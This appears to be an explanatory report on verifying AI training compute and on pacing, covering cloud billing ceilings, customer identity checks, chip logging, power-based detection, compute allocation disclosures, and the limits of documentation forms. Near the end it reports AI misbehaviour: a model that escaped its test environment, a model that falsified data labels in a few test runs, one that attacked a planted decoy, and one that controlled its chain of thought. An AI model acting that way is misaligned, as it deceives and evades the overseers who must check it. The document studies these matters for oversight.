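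Billing records are useful even if nobody knows what the job was, because they set an upper limit on its size. Suppose the imaginary developer rented its 8,192 H100s for thirty days. Running at peak speed the whole time, they could have performed at most

8,192 × 2,592,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The developer reported 8.4 × 10^24 for the main run, which is 40 per cent of this ceiling and therefore plausible. If it had reported 2 × 10^24, it would have been claiming to have used less than a tenth of the capacity it paid for, and an official would have good reason to ask why. But an official can't confirm from the invoice that the run stayed below 10^25, because 48 per cent utilisation would have been enough to reach it. An invoice is enough to rule that out only for smaller customers, since anyone who rented fewer than about 3,900 H100s for those thirty days could not have reached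 10^25 with 16-bit numbers.

*Governing Through the Cloud* uses the same arithmetic to estimate that a customer would need about 60,000 H100s, running for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation, to reach the old US threshold of 10^26 operations. The estimate is too high, because those chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and 38,000 would be enough. An official who looked only for customers with 60,000 or more chips would miss some that could cross the threshold.

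A cloud provider's total will often exceed a developer's correct declaration, because the chips also do work that the EU's counting rules exclude, such as evaluations, failed experiments and calculations repeated to save memory. A difference between the two figures therefore does not prove that the developer lied. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives an example in which a developer declares 10^25 FLOP for a run, but the chips perform 1.5 × 10^25 because some calculations are repeated.

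The ceiling also covers only what the customer rented from that provider. Splitting a frontier run among many providers would be difficult, because few have enough chips, but a single provider might not notice the split. Providers could share information to detect it, though this may raise problems under competition law.

### Identifying the customer

To find undeclared runs, officials first need to know who has access to enough chips. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose a solution from banking. *Know-your-customer* rules require banks to verify who their clients are and to report suspicious activity. Under the proposed scheme, US cloud providers would:

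- add up each customer's chip-hours, convert them into operations and start checks before the customer reaches a threshold, initially the compute used for models such as GPT-4
- record the company's legal identity, its directors and its *beneficial owners*, the people who control it or own at least a quarter of it
- ask for a general description of what the computing is for
- watch for changes, such as a pattern of use that doesn't fit the description
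- report high-risk customers to the government, for example those with unclear funding or a request for far more compute than current leading models need

None of this requires access to the customer's data, but Egan and Heim acknowledge that a provider may find it hard to verify the stated purpose.

Banking also shows how such a scheme can fail. US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and compliance was low. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Some customers split their transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice US law later made a crime. Compliance cost US financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. Egan and Heim expect a cloud scheme to cost much less because it would cover only a handful of customers. That was reasonable in 2023, but the number of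 customers will grow unless the threshold rises as training runs get larger.

On 29 January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a version of the scheme that would require US cloud firms and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The text, which Justia (2024) reproduces, relies on laws that give the president emergency powers over foreign transactions. According to a summary from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the government could also restrict malicious users' access to US cloud services.

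A provider would also have to report any transaction with a foreign customer that could result in the training of a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks, but only if it had "knowledge" of the transaction. According to Gibson Dunn's *US Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024), knowledge would include awareness that such a transaction was highly probable, and officials could infer that awareness from a provider's wilful blindness.

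The proposal was too broad for overseeing frontier training because it required identity checks on every foreign customer, including those with no interest in AI. Critics objected that this would harm privacy and do little to stop cyberattacks. It was also too narrow, because it left out American customers, who were supposed to report their own large runs to the government. Officials would therefore have had no cloud records to compare with the reports of most leading US developers. For this reason, *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends extending the checks to domestic developers of frontier models.

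The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. By then President Trump had rescinded Biden's order, which had called for the reports on foreign AI training. The duty to identify customers came from an earlier order that Trump issued in the last days of his first term, so a rule limited to identity checks would still have had a basis.

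The EU could adapt its know-your-customer rules for banks, but Erben and colleagues point out that about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe. The AI Office can demand information from a developer that sells its model in the EU, but reaching a cloud firm in another country would require that country's cooperation or a way to enforce EU law abroad. The same obstacle applies to using cloud records to check declared runs. For those runs, Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their providers for records and submit them as proof. A developer whose estimate was just below 10^25 might well want to do this.

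Officials could also map large computing clusters and their owners. They could use company announcements, such as Meta's statement that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s, and chip sellers could report large sales. Erben and colleagues also mention satellite images and energy tracking, but would keep intrusive monitoring as a last resort against high-risk companies suspected of persistent fraud.

A map shows only who could have trained a large model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a way to narrow down who did. Officials would subtract the computing use they had confirmed on a cluster from the cluster's total capacity. If too little capacity remained for a forbidden run, they could rule one out.

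This only works if the confirmed share is very high. An owner with 100,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours in a ninety-day quarter. If officials confirm 95 per cent of them, the remaining 10.8 million are enough, at 40 per cent utilisation, for 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold. The larger the owner, the smaller the unexplained share that could contain a reportable run. Similarly, a small measurement error at a large nuclear plant can amount to a bomb's worth of plutonium.

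### Developers that own their data centres

Cloud records are good evidence only if the provider has no reason to help its customer mislead officials. Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI supply their own computing, so their cloud records are another form of self-report. Other developers have close financial ties to their providers, and *Governing Through the Cloud* cites OpenAI with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon as examples. In these cases both companies profit from rapid progress and have an unusually strong incentive to collude on false reports.

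Egan and Heim suggest that companies with their own large clusters could be required to keep the same records as a cloud provider, but leave the details to further research. This would make lying more work and give employees specific records to dispute, but the company would still be keeping records on itself. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes outside checks, including a register of chip sales, unannounced inspections, a whistleblower scheme and possibly licences for providers.

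A chip register would show who owns the chips but not how the owner used them. At peak speed, 100,000 H100s could perform 3.1 × 10^27 operations in a year, enough to train one very large model or about 310 models at the EU threshold. To find out what a company trained, an inspector would need a record of what its chips did.

### Shavit's design for logs inside the chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out how chips could keep such a record even if their owner was determined to cheat. The design has six steps:

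1. At random moments, a chip's *firmware*, the low-level software that controls it, briefly pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The developer stores the copy. The firmware also computes a *hash*, a short code that would change if anyone altered the copy, and saves it where the developer cannot edit it.
2. The developer keeps a *training transcript* of every run, which contains the settings, the data in the order the model processed them, and full copies of the weights at intervals, called *checkpoints*.
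3. An inspector picks chips at random from a register of owners, checks their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to supply the transcript of the run that produced those weights.
5. The inspector re-runs a few parts of the transcript. Each time, the inspector starts from one checkpoint, trains on the listed data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The two should be very close, though not identical, because hardware introduces small variations.
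6. If the transcript holds up, the inspector uses it to work out the run's compute and check any rules on its data or settings.

The design relies on a model's weights being the nearly unique product of its training settings and data. A developer can easily write a false number on a form, but inventing a false training history that produces the same billions of weights would probably be very hard. Re-running a few parts of the training also takes far less compute than repeating all of it.

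Developers would not want to hand over their data and weights, so the re-running would happen on a *trusted cluster*, a small group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Until the re-running starts, the inspector would have only hashes of the transcript, which would commit the developer to one version without revealing it.

The inspector doesn't have to visit every chip. Suppose the limit is 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and a company with 100,000 H100s trains a model with twice that. The operations above the limit would occupy about 314 of its chips for a year at full speed, or 0.314 per cent of them. If a chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, there is a 95 per cent chance that it took at least one in the past thirty days. For a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one incriminating snapshot, the inspector must check

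ln(1 − 0.9) ÷ ln(1 − 0.00314 × 0.95) ≈ 771 chips a year

That is less than 1 per cent of the company's chips. With a limit of 1.27 × 10^26, about 60 inspections a year would be enough, but a limit at the size of GPT-3, a model from 2020, would require 24,300, so the method suits rules on very large runs. The calculation assumes a run of twice the limit because a snapshot from before the model reached the limit can't show that the run exceeded it.

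Shavit estimates that 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could look for training runs of about 10^25 FLOP across ten million chips worldwide. The International Atomic Energy Agency had about 280 inspectors in 2021. If the compute limit stayed fixed, more inspections would be needed as chips became faster and more numerous.

Shavit presents the design as a set of open problems. The most serious was that nobody had a provably reliable way to recognise a fake transcript, and researchers had already fooled earlier methods. The firmware would also have to distinguish training from other work that chips do, such as climate modelling. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use, many without the necessary security features. Two years later, Erben and colleagues judged that such a system could be highly effective but that the technology was not yet available.

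### What researchers have built since

Work on the transcript has progressed the most. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) built a system that records a fingerprint of the weights every time training updates them. It signs each entry and links it to the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. The system also replays randomly chosen updates to check that they follow the declared method. Liu and Sharma tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In a reference run with a model of about 2 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long with the system.

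On a thirty-day run, that slowdown would add almost six days. Shavit thought developers would accept a 1 per cent overhead much more readily than a 20 per cent one, so the overhead may still be too high for a frontier run. Liu and Sharma designed the system to help researchers trust one another's results, not to police companies. Its fast version assumes that the developer cannot copy or alter a disguised program that signs the entries, which is a strong assumption if the developer is a large company or a government. The record covers only the run that the developer chose to certify, so it can help detect understated runs but not undeclared ones.

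Another approach is the *zero-knowledge proof*, a mathematical certificate that shows a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. It could remove the need for a trusted cluster, but earlier versions were far too slow for large models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a prototype for language models that produces a proof in about a minute or less. An auditor can check the proof in under half a second. The prototype was fast in benchmarks, but these used synthetic numbers instead of real training data, so they don't yet show that it can certify an actual frontier run.

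Researchers have also tried to recognise training from electricity use, which could expose a data centre that trains models while claiming only to serve customers. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished training from both answering questions and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. The chip's own sensors provide similar information, but the owner's software reads them and could report false values. Deliberate disguise made some training harder to recognise but reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent.

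A regulator could not easily put a probe on every chip, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether a single meter for a whole building can detect training. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause about once a second to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. The method follows this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. In simulations, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of five-minute observations.

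That false-alarm rate would produce nearly three alarms a day at a data centre with no training run to detect. Combining a day's observations cut the rate to 0.1 per cent, and the method still detected at least 87 per cent of runs under the most effective disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tried. In small-scale training, that disguise also required roughly two to four times as much compute for the same result. These results are encouraging, but nobody has yet tested the method on a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar rhythm could trigger a false alarm. A meter also cannot show how large a run is or which model it is producing.

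Baker and colleagues compare the possible sources of evidence and list what each still lacks:

| Source of evidence | Would it work with existing chips? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Partly; owners might have to replace insecure chips | Designs that rival parties trust, and a way to verify the code and data from the logs |
| Devices that copy traffic between chips | Yes, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips | Suitable devices, and a method of confirming that a cluster ran only the declared job |
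| Power meters and similar sensors, combined with re-running | Yes | Tamper-proof enclosures, trusted clusters and tests for fake transcripts |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Yes | Certainty about how well they work, which depends on who knows and who talks |

They conclude that officials could start using the human sources with relatively little preparation, but that a determined state could probably evade the technical ones until engineers make substantial progress. Their standard is demanding because they have rival governments in mind. A regulator overseeing a company under its own laws can also fine it, question its staff and search its offices, so weaker technology might be enough.

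Most of the technical methods would also need new laws requiring chip makers to install logging firmware, owners to register their chips, or data centres to admit inspectors or meters. Shavit expects that an international group of governments would have to monitor chip production. Checking invoices is much simpler, because the records already exist. When developers report a compute figure, the EU or a US state could require them to attach a statement from their cloud provider giving the number of chips and the hours of use. Developers with their own data centres could attach a statement from the electricity company instead, though it would be less precise.

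## Publishing how a company divides its compute

Invoices and power meters help officials check the size of a single training run, but one run now reveals less about a model than it used to. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training, the first stage of training, took 90 to 99 per cent of a model's training compute, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, which Epoch AI wrote with policy writers from Google DeepMind. Developers now also rely heavily on synthetic data, reward models and training that teaches models to reason. The EU's count excludes some of this work, as well as the experiments companies run to find better methods.

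Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a form that covers all the chips a company uses. The company would publish, perhaps every two weeks, how much of its compute went to making models more capable, to serving customers and to other work. A company that had promised to slow down could then show that it had moved compute away from capabilities research. Lifland (2026) had named the idea a week earlier in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*.

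### Why a slowdown needs a count of all the chips

The proposal is part of a debate about *pacing* AI. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, summarises their reasoning as three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, full automation would be dangerous, and governments should be able to slow it down. The institute finds some empirical support for the first claim but considers the other two hard to measure.

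Lifland uses the word to mean any intervention that delays when AI reaches a given level of ability. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), uses it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to mean that companies should take enough time to make their models safe, without halting training.

Lifland argues that nearly every pacing plan short of switching off the chips depends on knowing what all the chips are doing. A regulator that has to approve each large training run must also know that no unapproved run is taking place on other chips. To enforce a rule that stops staff from using a new model for its first few months, officials would have to know which models were running inside the company.

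Lifland also argues that if researchers keep experimenting while a training run is on hold, they accumulate improvements that the company has not yet used. These could produce a sudden jump in ability when training resumes, and rivals could steal them in the meantime.

On 30 November, Anthropic postponed pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, but smaller-scale research continued and will make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). A breakdown of all Anthropic's compute would show how much research continued, which a form covering only large runs would miss.

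### From a log to a published table

The company first logs every job, with its chip-hours, the type of chip and the time. The other details depend on the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Who is responsible | What else the log records |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner of the job | Code and datasets; jobs and AI agents that it started; any agent that started it |
| Serving customers | Customer's account | Model; amount of text; whether the work feeds into training |
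| Using models internally | Internal account | Model; amount of text; whether the work feeds into training; research jobs that the model launched |
| Monitoring | Owner of the job | Model; amount of text; jobs that it monitored |

The log also keeps transcripts of what models read and wrote, except where the company has agreed not to store them. AI agents now start experiments themselves, and an auditor could follow the log's links between jobs from a coding assistant to the training job it launched.

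Dean and Larsen's sample log shows how an auditor could compare entries. One customer's job processes 41 million tokens in 310 chip-hours and another's processes 52,000 tokens in 0.4 chip-hours, so both use about 7.6 chip-hours per million tokens. The auditor would have reason to ask about an entry with ten times that rate, although a larger model or an older chip could explain the difference.

The company then converts its chips to one unit, such as H100-equivalents, and classifies each job using both AI software and human judgement. It also estimates idle time, which includes breakdowns, new equipment not yet in use and spare chips kept to replace failed ones. The table has to account for the whole stock, as the nuclear material balance does.

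In the sample disclosure, capabilities research takes 64 per cent of the company's compute and serving customers takes 19 per cent. Another 2 per cent is customer use that feeds back into training. Safeguard classifiers, models that detect misuse, take 4 per cent, and research that does little for capabilities takes another 4 per cent. The remaining 7 per cent is idle.

An illustration accompanying the proposal compares how a company divides its compute before and after pacing. Capabilities research falls from 66 per cent to 20 per cent, and serving customers rises to 51 per cent. The 66 per cent is probably the sample's 64 per cent plus the 2 per cent of customer use that feeds training.

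Percentages alone could make a slowdown look larger than it is. If the company's total compute grew 3.3-fold in the meantime, 20 per cent of the new total would equal 66 per cent of the old one. Readers would therefore need the total as well as the percentages.

Besides the breakdown, the company would publish its method, its conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects that are not capabilities research, chosen at random with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used.

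### How the conversion ratio changes the result

Suppose a company spends 100 million H100-hours serving customers and 40 million hours on a newer chip doing research. The share that goes to research depends on how many H100s the newer chip is worth:

| H100s per newer chip | Research (million H100-hours) | Total (million H100-hours) | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (raw hours) | 40 | 140 | 29% |
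| 2.0 | 80 | 180 | 44% |
| 2.5 | 100 | 200 | 50% |

If the company had promised to keep research below 45 per cent, it would have kept the promise at a ratio of 2.0 but broken it at 2.5. Raw hours are the most misleading measure here because they don't reflect that researchers have the better chips.

No single ratio for converting other chips into H100s is right for every job. A chip's peak speed is easy to look up, but *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that how much work it does in practice depends on its software and network. The same chips can perform very differently in two data centres. A newer chip might therefore count as 2.0 H100s for one task and 2.5 for another.

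Publishing the ratio, as Dean and Larsen recommend, lets readers see which one the company chose. To test a different ratio, readers would also need the raw hours for each type of chip and each use, which would fit in a short table. It would also help if all companies had to use the same ratios and restate earlier figures whenever the ratios changed.

### Which work makes a model more capable?

Dean and Larsen define capabilities work as anything that improves what models can do, even if it also makes them safer. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and using AI internally for any of these. They concede that a crisp definition is difficult, but think the exact wording matters little as long as a company cannot make large capability gains with compute it has classified as something else.

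Many jobs are hard to classify. Suppose a company trains its model to follow instructions precisely and to admit when it doesn't know something. The model becomes less likely to mislead a doctor, but also more useful to paying customers. Under the broad definition, this training is capabilities work, so a company that did more of it would appear to be speeding up.

Safety tests are hard to classify. The EU leaves evaluations out of its compute count on the grounds that they only diagnose, but engineers can also use a test that reveals a model's weaknesses to decide what to improve. One entry in the sample log pairs an evaluation program with a set of reinforcement learning environments. An auditor could not classify that job from the file names and would have to find out what the researchers did with the results.

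Specialised models are also difficult to classify. The Institute for Progress suggests that companies could redirect compute from risky research to applications such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a better AlphaFold produces a more capable AI, but it may not speed up AI research. If the classifier counted this training as capabilities work, a company that followed the institute's advice would get no credit.

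These choices could change the published figures considerably. If a quarter of the sample's capabilities research were mixed work of this kind, moving it to another category would cut the share from 64 per cent to 48, even with no false entries in the log. The broad definition at least prevents a company from lowering its figure by calling mixed work "safety". But under that definition, a limit on capabilities research would also limit some of the safety work that the extra time was meant for.

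An earlier proposal, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), tries to avoid the problem. The AI Futures Project expects a regulator to find it very hard to tell safety research from capabilities research, because the company knows more about its own research and most projects probably mix the two. The proposal would instead require companies to use a minimum share of their compute, eventually perhaps 25 per cent, for safety research that they publish, including nearly all the code. A company could still do capabilities research with that compute, but it would bear the whole cost and give the results to its competitors.

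If a company had to devote a share of its compute to published safety research, officials would mainly have to check that it had published the work, which is much easier than judging the work's purpose. But researchers might avoid testing safety methods on their company's best code, which would become public. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting at about 5 per cent. It also accepts that some of the research would advance capabilities. In its forecast, it assumes that devoting 25 per cent of compute to published safety research would advance capabilities as much as giving another 5 per cent directly to capabilities research.

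### What an audit could establish

Lifland argues that the auditor must check the company's chip inventory as well as its log, in case the log leaves some chips out.

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method would withstand strong incentives to misreport. They estimate that additional auditing could hold the error to about 6 per cent even under heavy pressure. That estimate comes from analysing the design, so it still needs to be tested at a real company.

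Whether a 6 per cent error is acceptable depends on what the company has promised. If the error is 6 per cent of all its compute, a declared share of 20 per cent for capabilities research could be as high as 26 per cent. That is still far below 66 per cent, so the audit could confirm a shift as large as the one in the illustration, but not a shift of 5 percentage points.

A published breakdown of compute also could not rule out a hidden training run. If a company owns 100,000 H100s, even 5 per cent of their chip-hours in a quarter is enough to exceed the EU's threshold. Officials would still need other evidence about individual runs.

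The random project descriptions would let outsiders help with the checking. If a tenth of the compute outside capabilities research were misclassified, the chance that at least one of 30 randomly drawn projects would be a misclassified one is

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96 per cent

If only 2 per cent were misclassified, the chance would fall to about 45 per cent, though repeating the draw every two weeks would soon raise it. However, readers would see only the company's description of the project, so the auditor would have to compare that description with the code.

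### Whether companies should have to publish

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish how they divide their compute in documents that carry penalties for false statements. They would start with the safety frameworks that large developers publish under California's SB 53, then move to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation. They expect the threat of liability to make chief executives and boards check their own records more carefully, but warn that leaders could still lie or be deceived by their staff. A company could also comply with the wording of the rule while defeating its purpose.

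In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that companies would respect the spirit of such documents. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 while keeping a separate safety policy, and thinks any company could game a risk report if it wanted to. A compute table would be somewhat harder to game, because its entries have to add up and an auditor can trace them to individual jobs. But deciding how to classify those jobs would still involve a good deal of judgement.

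The Institute for Progress takes a more cautious view of compulsion. Its staff, Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, ask companies to publish more about five subjects:

- the science of AI progress in general
- how well AI can automate particular research tasks
- each company's progress towards automating its research
- how it manages the risks, and any incidents
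- the values and principles it trains its models to follow

A compute breakdown would fit best under the third subject. Fist and colleagues would leave disclosure on the first three subjects to companies and industry norms, and apply legal duties only to risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how models should behave. They think commercial concerns are manageable because the leading companies probably already know most of the general science. They also think the public interest in how far each company has automated its research outweighs the company's interest in secrecy.

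Voluntary publication would be easier to introduce, but it relies on the companies that have been least willing to disclose compute, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. It would also make comparison harder, because each company could choose its own categories and conversion ratios.

Two bills in Congress would require developers to report on their internal models, but neither report would show how much compute a company spends on research. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would periodically send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require a report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can substantially speed up or automate AI research. Fist and colleagues describe both as dealing with risks and incidents.

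Limiting that compute would be much harder legally than asking about it. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objects that nobody has used the existing statutes to slow a technology down, and that writing a rule usually takes 12 to 24 months, after which a single judge could block it. The reader also points out that Congress designed the Defense Production Act to make factories produce more. These objections apply less to a reporting rule like the one BIS based on the same act.

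Competition law is another obstacle if companies agree to slow down together. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that US courts could treat such a deal as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Publishing a fortnightly table would add to this risk, because each company could use it to check whether its rivals were keeping to the deal. Reporting only to an auditor or the government would reduce the risk, and Lifland considers public disclosure desirable but not essential.

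Other critics doubt that pacing is measurable or wise. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier. A compute breakdown avoids that problem by measuring how much compute goes into research, but it doesn't show whether progress has slowed, because a company might find a better method while using fewer chips. The AI Futures Project would therefore also test models and adjust the required shares of compute based on the results.

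The most common objection is that China would overtake the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. It concludes that limiting compute would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. The objection applies more to limiting compute than to publishing a breakdown, because a company can report its compute without reducing it.

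### What companies have disclosed

The AI Futures Project thought companies were unlikely to publish their compute allocation unilaterally, because doing so is not in their competitive interest. As of early December 2026, no frontier company seems to have published a full breakdown. Several have described changes in how they use their resources, but in terms that are hard to compare.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August OpenAI paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its testing environment. The company said its new safety monitoring required about 20 per cent extra compute, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). In September its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said it had shifted between 5 and 10 per cent of its computing resources from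 training to safety, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

These figures might describe the same change, since a 20 per cent overhead on work that uses a quarter to a half of a company's compute is 5 to 10 per cent of the total. They might also describe separate changes or use different definitions of safety. Readers could tell which if OpenAI reported both figures as shares of its total compute and listed what it counted.

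This kind of disclosure would not settle every dispute about compute. In February, ten current and former employees said OpenAI had moved resources from experimental research to improving the models behind ChatGPT, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). Chen replied that long-term, foundational research still accounted for most of the company's compute and investment. Dean and Larsen's table could not show who was right, because it would probably count both kinds of work as capabilities research.

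By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described the company as pacing the development and release of its models, including by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's account of its six-week delay gives more detail about staff than about chips. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, security and compliance, and more than 100 other employees are following. A breakdown of its compute would show whether it had also moved chips from capabilities work to these areas.

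*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published with the announcement, calls for laws on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei had earlier called them the key step in making pacing commitments verifiable, and they would be well placed to audit a compute log. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit them, but Mowshowitz finds that neither has yet given the full access it promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

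## What a form can and cannot record about the inside of a model

An auditor could trace every job in a company's compute log and still not know what the resulting models had learned. *Model internals* are a model's weights, the activity they produce when it runs, and the features and dispositions it has learned. These internals determine whether a model can help someone make a weapon, and whether it will follow its instructions when nobody is checking. A form can collect only what the developer knows or can find out about them.

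### Known facts, test results and unread contents

| Group | Typical fields | How the developer gets an answer | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known facts | Parameters, architecture, amount of data, stages of training | Looks in its own records | Compares them with logs, invoices and the file of weights |
| Test results | Scores on capability tests, red-teaming, interpretability findings | Runs an experiment on the model | Repeats the experiment |
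| Unread contents | What the model has learned; what it would do in conditions nobody has tried | No reliable method yet | No reliable method yet |

A developer knows its model's parameter count exactly, and the EU's documentation form has fields for this and for the architecture. A company that leaves such facts out of a public document has chosen to withhold them. *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a long public report on the model's safety, covers training in a few paragraphs that give neither the model's size nor its compute. A law could require both companies to fill in these fields.

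A test result depends on the kind of test as well as on the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* distinguishes three common approaches. In a *relative capability assessment*, the developer compares a new model with one it already considers safe. In a *bottleneck assessment*, it tests the model for a skill that experts think most would-be attackers lack, such as laboratory technique. In a *threat simulation*, people attempt a large part of a simulated attack, with and without the model, and researchers compare their success. Simulations give more direct evidence about danger than sets of questions, but take much longer. A box marked "tested for biological risk" would not show which approach the developer had used.

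Scores need counting rules, just as FLOP totals do. A model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it, so OpenAI counts refusals as correct in some biology tests to get an upper limit on ability. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and refuses 25. Its score is 40 per cent without the adjustment and 65 per cent with it. If the next version also gets 40 right but refuses 35, its adjusted score rises to 75 per cent, although it may be no more capable. *GPT 6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* suggests that this effect explains the few large jumps in Astra's biology scores.

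The developer of a 100-billion-parameter model has all its weights in a file of about 200 gigabytes, assuming two bytes per weight. The developer can copy the file and prove that nobody has altered it, but no one can yet list what the model knows by reading the weights.

### The argument from unknown internals

There is a simple argument that forms cannot reach the third group:

1. A form collects only what the person filling it in knows.
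2. Developers do not know much of what their models' weights encode.
3. Therefore no field on a form can supply that information.

The evidence for the second premise is good. OpenAI found that Astra could control its *chain of thought*, the working text a model writes before it answers, much better than the previous model could. This makes the text less trustworthy as a record of how the model reached its answer. OpenAI had the weights and all the training records, but it was still looking for the cause of the change when it released the model. It was fairly confident that neither the model's architecture nor direct grading of the text was responsible.

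In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low" instead of "very low", because it was less certain after companies disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had no instrument that would have settled its doubts in advance, whereas a nuclear plant operator who doubts the figure for a can of plutonium can weigh the can again.

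The first premise is too strong, because a form can make a developer find something out. If a field requires a test result, a developer that has not run the test must run it or leave the field visibly blank. A form can also require the developer to give outside testers access and to state how uncertain it is. The conclusion should therefore be only that a form cannot supply what no available test reveals.

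How much this leaves out depends on the tests. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, gave Astra a simulated research task in which the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. If Apollo had run the task only 100 times, the chance of seeing even one falsification would have been

1 − (1 − 0.0017)^100 ≈ 16 per cent

The developer could then have truthfully reported that testers saw no falsification. A field for the number of runs would let readers see this risk. But no number of runs of one task would show how the model behaves in a different one. OpenAI tested whether models attack a planted decoy when they cannot solve a hard hacking problem. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked the decoy in 55.4 per cent of attempts and Astra in none, but OpenAI warns that this provides limited evidence about other tasks.

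Statements of uncertainty are most useful when they give a numerical range. "Low" and "very low" are difficult to compare across companies, whereas later evidence can contradict a range. The evaluation organisation METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz used that estimate in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* to dispute Anthropic's decision that its new model had not reached the company's threshold for automating research. Without a number, outsiders would have found the decision much harder to challenge.

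### What training compute predicts

Regulators use a training run's known compute total as a stand-in for the model's unread contents. The justification comes from *scaling laws*, the regular patterns in how a language model's *loss* falls as developers use more compute and data. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. If the model gave the correct token a probability of one in four, the loss for that token is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. At one in three, it is about 1.10. The model's loss is the average over a large body of text. In Erben and colleagues' data on 231 language models, larger training runs clearly tend to have lower losses.

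A model's average loss may barely change when a dangerous skill improves. Suppose one token in 10,000 comes from text about troubleshooting virology experiments. If the model's loss on that text falls from 2 to 1, that lowers its overall loss by only 0.0001. Two models with almost the same loss could therefore differ greatly in how much they could help someone work with a virus.

Erben and colleagues report that compute correlates weakly with average performance across many tasks. This correlation is enough to forecast results on existing benchmarks, but compute does not reliably predict performance on individual tasks. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* adds that models occasionally show abilities that nobody had predicted from their training. An official who reads "2 × 10^26 operations" on a form can reasonably expect a strong model, but cannot tell from that figure which tasks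 it will do well.

Training after the main run weakens the link further, because it can greatly improve particular skills with modest compute. Recent models have also improved quickly between versions. *Anthropic doubles a science benchmark score with Fable 5.1* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6 per cent on a benchmark of scientific research tasks. Fable 5, released about three months earlier, had scored 24.7 per cent. Readers would need the compute for both versions to judge whether the gain came from much more training or from better methods.

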